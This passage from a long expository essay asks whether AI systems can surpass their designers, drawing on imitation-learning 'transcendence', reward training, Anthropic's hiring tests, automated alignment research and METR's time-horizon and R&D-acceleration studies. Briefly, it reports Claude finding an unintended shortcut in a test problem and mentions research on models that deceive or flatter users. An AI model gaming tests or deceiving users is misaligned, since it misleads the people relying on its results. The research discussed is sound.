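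In a later essay defending Lovelace in The American Scholar, Mark Halpern argues that a computer cannot think but "preserves our thoughts in executable form". This describes a payroll program well, but it fits Samuel's program less well because nobody had thought of the final weights before the machine found them.

Samuel's point about aims is also less reassuring than it seems. The owner of Wiener's imaginary bottle factory chose its aim himself, and it bankrupted him. Samuel could also be sure of his program's aim only because he had written a single term that fixed it. He contrasted this method with what he called the neural-net approach, which trains a randomly connected network by reward and punishment. He thought that approach might lead to general-purpose learning machines but was far from practical. Current language models come from that line of work, and no engineer writes a term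 that fixes their aims, so his evidence about where aims come from does not apply to them without further argument.

Samuel never accepted Wiener's warnings. In comments for an editor of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) expected computers to take over many tasks that people had thought only humans could do. Yet he called Wiener's later concern about automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings. These views are consistent, because he thought machines could become very capable without acquiring purposes of their own.

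### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann examined the idea that nothing exceeds its source by asking what machines can build. In a 1948 lecture he observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. Living things, however, produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over the course of evolution simple organisms have given rise to complicated ones. Von Neumann proposed that automata below a certain threshold of complexity can build only things simpler than themselves, while those above it can build their equals or something more complicated.

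He supported this with a design for a machine that reproduces itself:

- A constructor builds any machine whose description it receives.
- A copier duplicates descriptions without interpreting them.
- A controller has the constructor build a machine from a description, then has the copier duplicate the description, and places the copy in the new machine.

If the description covers these three parts together, the machine builds a complete replica of itself, including the description. If someone adds another device to the description, the offspring will have a working device that its parent lacked and will pass it on.

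Von Neumann's design refutes the principle that a product must be simpler than its maker. It is weaker evidence that a machine can surpass its designer's intellect, because the parent already carries the plan for the extra device, and something has to supply that plan. Random changes to the description could supply it if the environment eliminates the bad ones, which is Ashby's argument again. Von Neumann also had no exact measure of complexity and put no figure on the threshold, and a more complicated machine is not necessarily better at anything.

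Turing compared minds to atomic piles. When a neutron enters a pile below the critical size, the disturbance soon dies away, while in a larger pile it keeps growing. He suggested that most human minds are like the small pile and produce, on average, less than one idea for each idea they receive. In a few minds, one idea can grow into a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be made to work like those few, but he said the comparison tended to produce belief and did not claim it was a convincing argument.

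### The argument from Gödel's theorem

One mathematical argument is meant to show that machines must fall short of people. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. For any consistent system *F* that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, he showed how to construct a statement *G* that amounts to "*F* has no proof of this statement". If *F* proved *G*, it could also prove that a proof of *G* exists, which contradicts *G*. So a consistent *F* does not prove *G*, and *G* is therefore true.

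The British philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that any machine corresponds to some such system. He reasoned that a person can see that the machine's *G* is true but the machine cannot prove it, so no machine can be equivalent to a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and concluded that human understanding involves something that no computation can reproduce.

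The standard reply is that Gödel's theorem shows only that if *F* is consistent, then *G* is true. A machine working within *F* can prove that too. To assert *G* itself, a person has to know that *F* is consistent, and nobody has a way of knowing this for a system rich enough to match a human mathematician. The argument from Gödel's theorem also assumes that human mathematical reasoning is consistent, and mathematicians do make mistakes.

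Turing had answered an earlier version of this argument in 1950. He agreed that any given machine must answer some questions wrongly or not at all, but replied that nobody had proved the human intellect is free of such limits. A person who finds a question that a machine can't answer correctly has also outdone only that machine. Another machine could prove *G* by taking it as an extra axiom, although it would then have an unprovable statement of its own.

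Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, the limit they described might matter little in practice. Samuel's program beat him at checkers even though it could not have proved its own Gödel statement.

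## How a trained system passes the people it learned from

Ashby's imagined chess player and Samuel's checkers program could surpass their designers because they learned from the results of games. In its first stage of training, a language model learns only from text that people wrote. Its average penalty is lowest when its probabilities match how often people choose each next word. If people get something wrong 40 per cent of the time, a perfectly trained model gives the mistake a probability of 40 per cent. So it seems the model could at best equal the people it imitates.

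### The vote hidden in an average

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this reasoning fails. They suppose that *k* experts supply the training data. Asked a question *x*, expert *i* gives the answer *y* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*), and a reward measures how good each answer is. *R*(*f*) is the average reward that *f* earns on a set of test questions. With unlimited data, an ideal learner ends up with the average of the experts:

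*f̂*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) [*f*₁(*y*|*x*) + … + *f*ₖ(*y*|*x*)]

Transcendence is the case in which the model earns more than the best single expert:

*R*(*f̂*) > max *R*(*f*ᵢ)

If a model samples its answers at random with exactly these probabilities, its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, so it cannot exceed the best expert's. If three experts score 50, 60 and 70, the model scores 60 on average.

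A setting called temperature controls how the software that runs a language model samples answers. At a temperature of 1, the software draws answers in proportion to their probabilities, and near 0 it almost always takes the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model transcends at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing the most probable answer beats the best expert. That choice amounts to a majority vote, because the answer with the highest average probability is the one the experts give most often.

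Suppose that in any chess position each expert finds the right move 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks more or less at random among many bad ones. A model trained on their moves learns the average of their choices, which gives the right move a probability of 60 per cent and each bad move only a few per cent. If the model samples from these probabilities, it is right 60 per cent of the time, like its teachers, but if it takes the most probable move, it is always right. This would still work if the experts found the right move only 20 per cent of the time, as long as no single bad move were as common.

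Now suppose that 60 per cent of the experts make the same mistake and the rest are right. A model that samples its moves is right 40 per cent of the time, but one that takes the most probable move is always wrong. Taking the most probable move works like a majority vote, which removes errors scattered among the experts but repeats any error that most of them share.

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on human chess games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character in a written record of the moves, without being given the rules or shown the board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three reduced levels. At a temperature near 0, the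 models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, but the model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass that rating.

Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Most of the benefit came from a few positions, probably those in which weaker players sometimes blunder.

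Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1500 model's failure to a lack of diversity. In their view, a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but the gap between a 1500 player and a 2000 player is not just random slips. Players at 1500 mostly lack the same knowledge, so a vote among them cannot supply it. Consistent with this, the players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because it comes from only three models and leaves out most middle-game positions, which occur only once in the data. They also warn that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond human experts.

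### Teachers who know different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the voting effect "skill denoising" and describes two other ways a model can outperform everyone it learned from. In "skill selection", the model answers each question as the people who know that subject would. In "skill generalization", it combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

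The researchers tested all three on a network of facts about people, countries and so on, replacing the names with fictional ones so that no model could know the facts already. Each simulated expert knew a fixed share of the facts and, in the tests of denoising and selection, held false beliefs about the rest. The researchers generated short paragraphs from each expert's beliefs, trained a language model on those paragraphs and asked it to complete the true facts.

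Denoising worked even when each of 100 experts knew only 20 per cent of the facts. The model got more than 80 per cent right at a temperature of 0, but at a temperature of 1 it did about as well as a single expert.

People who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, which can make a vote fail. Selection matters because the vote can still succeed if people write more about what they know. In the chess example where 60 per cent of experts share a mistake, the right move would make up 57 per cent of the record if each of the other experts wrote twice as much. Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas, gave the experts different strengths and varied how closely the experts kept to those strengths. With enough experts who mostly wrote about their own areas, the model got nearly everything right, although each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts. The proof that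 sampling never beats the best expert does not apply here, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

Generalization was much harder. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that writer was born. Neither can say where the book's author was born. A model with a billion parameters learned nearly all the single facts but correctly answered only 34 per cent of questions that combined two of them, against 20 per cent for simple guessing shortcuts. Rephrasing the single facts in varied ways raised its accuracy to 37 per cent. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60 per cent, because the model then had to recall two known facts in turn.

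Abreu and colleagues built their simulated experts to meet the conditions, so their experiments show that a model can exploit varied teachers, but not how often real text offers such variety. They also compare the model with the best individual expert. The expert on the book and the expert on its author could answer the combined question by talking to each other, so a model can outdo each of its teachers and still do worse than an organisation whose staff consult one another. The taxonomy leaves out "skill discovery", where a model finds something that its teachers' combined knowledge does not contain. A system probably needs information from a source other than imitation to do that.

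### Self-play and search

One such source is self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns from who wins, as Samuel's program did with its copies Alpha and Beta. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, began with random moves and used no human games. It searched through possible continuations before each move, then adjusted its neural network to predict the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. Each improvement to the network made the next search better. Its successor, AlphaZero, also learned chess and, as Zhang and colleagues note, far surpassed earlier champion programs such as Stockfish.

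Human ability doesn't limit how good a program can become through self-play, because no human supplies the moves. The opponent improves along with the program, so the games remain a useful test. One side wins every game of Go, so even random play gives the program something to learn from.

Search can help even without learning. Stockfish looks ahead on the same principle as Samuel's program. Its evaluation of a position may be imperfect, but looking ahead exposes mistakes that would not be obvious from the current position. Search requires working out exactly what each move leads to, which the rules of chess make possible with very little computation.

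Most of a language model's tasks have no such simulator. Developers can still get some of the benefit of search by having the model answer the same question many times, then taking the most common answer or using a program to check the answers and pick one. Taking the most common answer is another majority vote, among the model's own attempts, and it can fail in the same way if the model tends to repeat one mistake.

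### Training on checkable answers

Developers can also use the checking program during training, as described earlier. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the usual checkers: a program that compares the answer with a known one, a compiler, a set of software tests, and a program that checks each step of a formal proof. A reward model can also mark the answers.

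In a common version, the model writes a group of answers to one problem, and the checker gives each a reward *r* of 1 or 0. The software then calculates how much better or worse each answer is than the group:

advantage = (*r* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the steps in the right answers more probable and the steps in the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that problems just beyond a model's ability are the most likely to give it no training signal.

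### New ability or greater reliability?

This weakness is at the centre of a dispute about whether training on checkable answers teaches a model anything new. The sceptics give the trained model and the base model, which is the same model before this training, many attempts at each problem, and count a problem as solved if any attempt is right. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem at each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1 per cent, 256 attempts give a chance of about 92 per cent. If training only makes existing solutions more probable, the trained model's advantage should shrink as the number of attempts grows.

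Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the advantage reversed. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
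|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The trained model did far better than its base model when given one attempt per problem, but slightly worse when given 256. In another test, on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, a trained model solved 19 given enough attempts, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. Because a model may guess a right answer by luck if it tries often enough, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school-level problems it solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25.

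They suggest that language models differ here from AlphaGo Zero because there are so many possible texts that a model starting from random output would almost never earn a reward. Developers therefore start with a model that already imitates people, which makes rewards possible but also keeps the model's attempts close to what it could already produce. Distillation, which is further training on solutions written by a stronger model, did raise the number of problems solved, even when the model was allowed many attempts at each one.

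*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports mostly similar results. It examined 29 school-level problems that a model got right only after training, and the base model solved every one within 64 attempts. Much of the early improvement came from putting answers in the required format. But when the researchers continued training for another 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30 to 41 per cent even with formatting errors ignored.

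The case for new ability rests largely on problems with many steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, observe that a model with a 30 per cent chance of getting each step right completes five steps about 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises that chance to 70 per cent, the model completes all five about 17 per cent of the time. They trained models only on single operations in made-up algebraic systems and tested them on chains of two to five. Success on the chains closely followed the product of the success rates on the steps. They also found that some skills got worse while the average improved, which fits the losses in the table above.

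Whether this counts as new ability depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if it fails every one of a large number of attempts, such as 128. A model with a 0.24 per cent chance of success per attempt has about a 27 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and about a 91 per cent chance in 1,000, so it could be judged to lack the ability after 128 attempts but to have it after 1,000.

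Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, argue that the two sides studied problems of different difficulty. They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The models first learned problems with 2 to 10 operations. Further training with rewards never increased the number of these they could solve when given 128 attempts at each. It did increase the number of harder problems they could solve, provided the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the models could already occasionally solve. Rewards for problems in a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, didn't help when the original text contained almost no examples from that setting, but they did help when simple examples from it made up 1 per cent of the text.

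Cai and colleagues tried to push models past this limit. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, gave it a teacher's written solutions to about 20 of them, and then resumed training with rewards. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training with rewards lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the method uses a teacher, the result doesn't show that rewards alone would have produced the gain.

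In the most recent study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined where training changes a model's answers. They used a small model whose accuracy on 120 competition problems had risen from 10 to 19 per cent with training. They let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4 per cent of positions. This recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35 per cent on its own. Each substitution also changed what the base model wrote next, and the answers became nearly twice as long. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model.

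Most of this evidence suggests that training small and medium-sized models with rewards has mainly made their existing abilities more reliable. It can also extend those abilities to somewhat harder problems under the right conditions. These results are weaker evidence about the largest models, whose developers can train them for much longer.

The dispute also matters less for surpassing people than it may seem, because it is about whether a model surpasses its earlier version, not its designers. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use to anyone who can't tell which attempt is right. If training makes it succeed most of the time, it may outperform people who could not solve the problem at all, even if the base model could already produce every step of the solution.

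### What each route needs

A system trained by imitation can outperform its teachers if they are diverse, meaning that they make different mistakes or write mainly about what they know. Training on checkable answers requires a clear measure of success and a model that already succeeds sometimes. Search and self-play require a simulator that is practical to run many times and a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Chess meets all of these conditions. Drug development has a measure of success, since a trial can show whether patients recover, but each trial is slow and expensive.

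Some tasks lack diverse teachers, a clear measure of success and a practical simulator. A government deciding how to regulate a new technology has few experienced people to learn from, and they may share the same blind spots. The results take years to appear, and people disagree about whether they are good. Nobody can rerun the country under a different law, and Ashby's machine for choosing economic policy would have had the same problem. Keeping control of a machine more capable than any before it may also be a task of this kind, because nobody has done it and a failed attempt could do too much harm to risk another.

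A system might still become better than people at tasks that lack a clear measure. Developers can use a reward model in place of the measure, though it is limited by its raters' judgement. Skills learned on tasks with a clear measure might also carry over to tasks without one. Testing how far they do is hard because it requires some way of marking the work.

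## What counts as surpassing designers, and where it has happened

A system trained against a clear measure of success can surpass the people it learned from. Whether any system has surpassed its designers depends on four choices about what to compare. The comparison can cover one domain or all of them. It can look for faster work, more copies working at once, or better work. It can be with one designer, the best specialist, or the whole organisation with its tools, and it can allow equal or unlimited time. These options combine into 36 different claims, and proving one rarely proves another.

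Working faster or running more copies can improve the quality of the result. A faster worker can try more ideas before a deadline and hand in something better, though this advantage shrinks when there is no deadline. A hundred copies can try a hundred ideas at once, which helps if someone can pick out the best. A system that beats people given equal time may therefore have won because it is faster. Beating people who can take as long as they like would show that its best work is better than theirs.

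### Anthropic's hiring test

More than 1,000 applicants have taken the chip-programming test that Hume wrote for Anthropic, and successive Claude models have outscored a growing share of them. By May 2025, over half of the applicants would have scored higher by letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet do the whole task. After Claude Opus 4 beat almost everyone, Hume wrote a second version that started where that model began to struggle, and cut the time limit from four hours to two.

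Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score on the second version, but both had help. Claude first stopped at the point where most people do, because it wrongly concluded that the speed of the chip's memory ruled out any further gain. It found a way around this apparent limit only after Hume told it how low a cycle count was possible. The person with the best score had relied heavily on Claude 4.

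Anthropic also ran Claude in a harness (software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions) that let it use much more computation on the problem. Fewer cycles are better.

| Model and conditions | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Opus 4, many hours in the harness | 2,164 |
| Opus 4.5, ordinary session (about equal to the best human score in 2 hours) | 1,790 |
| Opus 4.5, 2 hours in the harness | 1,579 |
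| Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 |
| Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 |

Claude's count was 12 per cent lower in the harness than in the ordinary session, and another nine and a half hours lowered it by a further 6 per cent. Given equal time, Claude matched the best applicants in the ordinary session and beat them in the harness, but the best human solution without a time limit was still well ahead.

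Claude's skill varied even within one domain, writing efficient programs. For a third version of the test, Hume adapted a hard problem from his own work. Opus 4.5 found a shortcut he had not thought of, and when he closed it off, the model solved the problem the intended way once it had more time to think. Engineers on many platforms have struggled with that problem, so Claude had plenty of examples to draw on. Hume then wrote puzzles that resemble little existing code, for an imaginary machine with a tiny and very awkward set of instructions. Claude failed the first one he tried, and colleagues with less experience of such puzzles than Hume could still outperform it.

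One of Hume's colleagues also scored higher on the puzzles than any applicant had, so Anthropic's own engineers may be harder to beat than its applicants. Hume says the work left to Anthropic's performance engineers is difficult debugging, system design and working out how to verify that their systems are correct. These skills are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background, so a two-hour test leaves out the work where people were still most needed.

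### AI systems against AI researchers

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the company's models with researchers on a task closer to building AI. With each new model, Anthropic supplies code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

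These figures are Anthropic's own. The company calls the result superhuman but warns in a footnote against relying on the multiple, which depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and does not carry over to real training. The human figure also covers at most one working day by one skilled person, so it doesn't show what the best specialist could do in a month.

Anthropic reports a similar contest on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had about ten times as much working time, assuming the two researchers worked roughly 80 hours between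 them. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran a larger comparison, also largely from within Anthropic. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce faults in small language models, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method got about half an hour of training on one processor. Its score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

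closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method that raised a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8 would close half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the results from each fault's benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero overall. It also had to leave the model's general abilities intact.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea that preserved general abilities scored above zero.

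Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which inflates it. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a random error of about 2 points, the top score would on average be about 5 points too high. The agents' leading methods did improve on the untrained models on a benchmark the agents never saw, so luck does not explain all of their gains. The researchers add that specialists at the leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

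Another trial comes closer to comparing an AI system with a whole organisation. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Its best result was 65 per cent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covers only the faults Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the scores do not show how the two versions compare in alignment overall.

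In all these contests, the AI had a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Opus 4.8, the same model that had beaten the 28 researchers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and time on rented processors. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. One paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

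The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People patched one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable prose. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The agents lacked judgement about research. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and inconclusive tests. An AI reviewer attached to the agents did not recommend acceptance in any of fifteen rounds, and its criticisms overlapped with many that the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

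Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own way of answering the question. They had worked on their questions for months, longer than the agents had, but a lack of time doesn't explain why the agents stopped exploring so early. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures. The original experiments used the same model as the alignment experiment, so the model can't easily explain the contrast in results. A more likely explanation is that an agent with a score can find out quickly that an idea has failed, while an agent without one has to judge when to persist.

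Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement in its own researchers' sessions. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64 per cent of the time. It preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, a model five months older, 51 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A model exactly as good as the researchers would also tend to win where they had chosen badly and lose where they had chosen well, so the improvement between models is better evidence than either percentage alone.

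### Inside the companies

AI systems at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, already work more hours than its researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents were active for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. But over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Interventions could range from a small correction to a new plan, so it's unclear from this figure how much the agents could have done alone. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities. OpenAI produced these figures itself, using an AI system to classify which tasks had succeeded.

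Customers divide the work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 per cent of those about how to do it. When users seemed to know the subject, 28 to 33 per cent of sessions ended in verified success, compared with 15 per cent for novices. This is evidence that human knowledge still helps. The division of decisions is weaker evidence of who makes them better, because people may keep decisions that Claude would make well.

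A huge gain on one task can go with a modest gain for the organisation. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Speeding up one part of a process has a limited effect on the whole because the other parts still take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. For example, making half of the work 52 times as fast would make the whole only 1.96 times as fast. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it.

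How much AI has sped up Anthropic's research is disputed. In a public document in August 2026, the company said the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, read that version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

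METR read the private report during an 11-week investigation in which it also examined other internal data and interviewed staff. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, published in November. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. Staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

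The staff figure deserves little weight. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic report for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to estimate such effects accurately. The benchmark result is stronger but difficult for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The estimate also depends on unreleased models, and thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public ones could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace. In a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions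 but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding things up. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

Even if the doubling is real, it is the difference between Anthropic using its latest models and Anthropic a year earlier. An AI system would surpass the organisation only if it could develop better models without the staff. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

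### Time horizons

METR also produces the most widely quoted general measure of what AI agents can do. It times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The standard method assumes that the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t* is

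1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

where *h* is the horizon and *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* were 0.7, a model with a horizon of 16 hours would complete 89 per cent of two-hour tasks but only 20 per cent of 64-hour ones. It would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about four hours. The horizon describes difficulty rather than endurance, and the model may take much less time than a person would. Nor does it mark the point at which models overtake people, since someone who can do a 16-hour task may well succeed at it more than half the time.

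Horizons have grown quickly. Anthropic cites METR's results of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Mythos Preview's result was "at least" 16 hours, which METR described as near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. A model that passes nearly every task in the set would get almost the same score whether its horizon was 20 hours or 200.

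The choice of tasks and timings also affects the numbers. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

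The human times are uncertain as well. METR averages the times of successful attempts and estimates the times for tasks that no tester completed. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon of 16 hours might then really be 7 or 37 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

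METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports continued exponential progress in some areas but weaker results on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the experiment with the rejected papers, said this did not surprise him.

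Ramez Naam, a more thorough sceptic, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such measures greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out most of the mess of real projects. He points to internal data from OpenAI and Google, in which agents handle much shorter tasks than METR's chart would suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of real task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time also grew far more slowly than forecasts based on the chart had implied. Naam accepts that the systems are impressive but objects to using the curve to predict when superintelligence will arrive. METR's own results on judgement partly support him, but data from everyday use is also biased, because people choose which tasks to delegate and may hold back long ones that an agent could do.

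### Whether ability has a single scale

One could reject the whole comparison by arguing that intelligence is not a single quantity. Calling one mind smarter than another overall assumes a common scale for their abilities. If abilities vary separately, a system can be far better than its designers at one thing and worse at another, and there is no fact about which is more intelligent overall. It would then be a mistake to extend a single curve of intelligence until it crosses "human level" and expect everything to change at that point.

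Claude's record gives this objection some support. A model family that sped up training code 52-fold also failed at unfamiliar puzzles and could not tell promising research from unpromising research. Abilities differ less when models are compared only with each other. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) measures Claude models against a general index built from many benchmarks. The models do better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general scores predict, but for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 the gap in mathematics is within one point. So language models' abilities tend to rise together, although the index does not measure how their strengths compare with people's.

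The objection is weaker against the idea of superintelligence, because a superintelligent system would be ahead on essentially every scale, and nobody would need to combine the scales to recognise it. But the objection does remove one reason to expect such a system soon, which is the assumption that progress in programming must also bring progress in judgement.

People can lose the ability to oversee one kind of work while remaining ahead of AI in most others. Checking code, for example, requires skill at finding faults in code, and being wiser about what the company should build doesn't help with that. Anthropic now has Claude review proposed changes to its code. In a retrospective test, the company estimated that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website. Its engineers had missed all of those bugs. The test is not a fair comparison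 between Claude and the engineers, because it looked only at bugs that people had missed, and a reviewer that raised many false alarms would catch them too. But it does show that experts can need help checking work in their own field.

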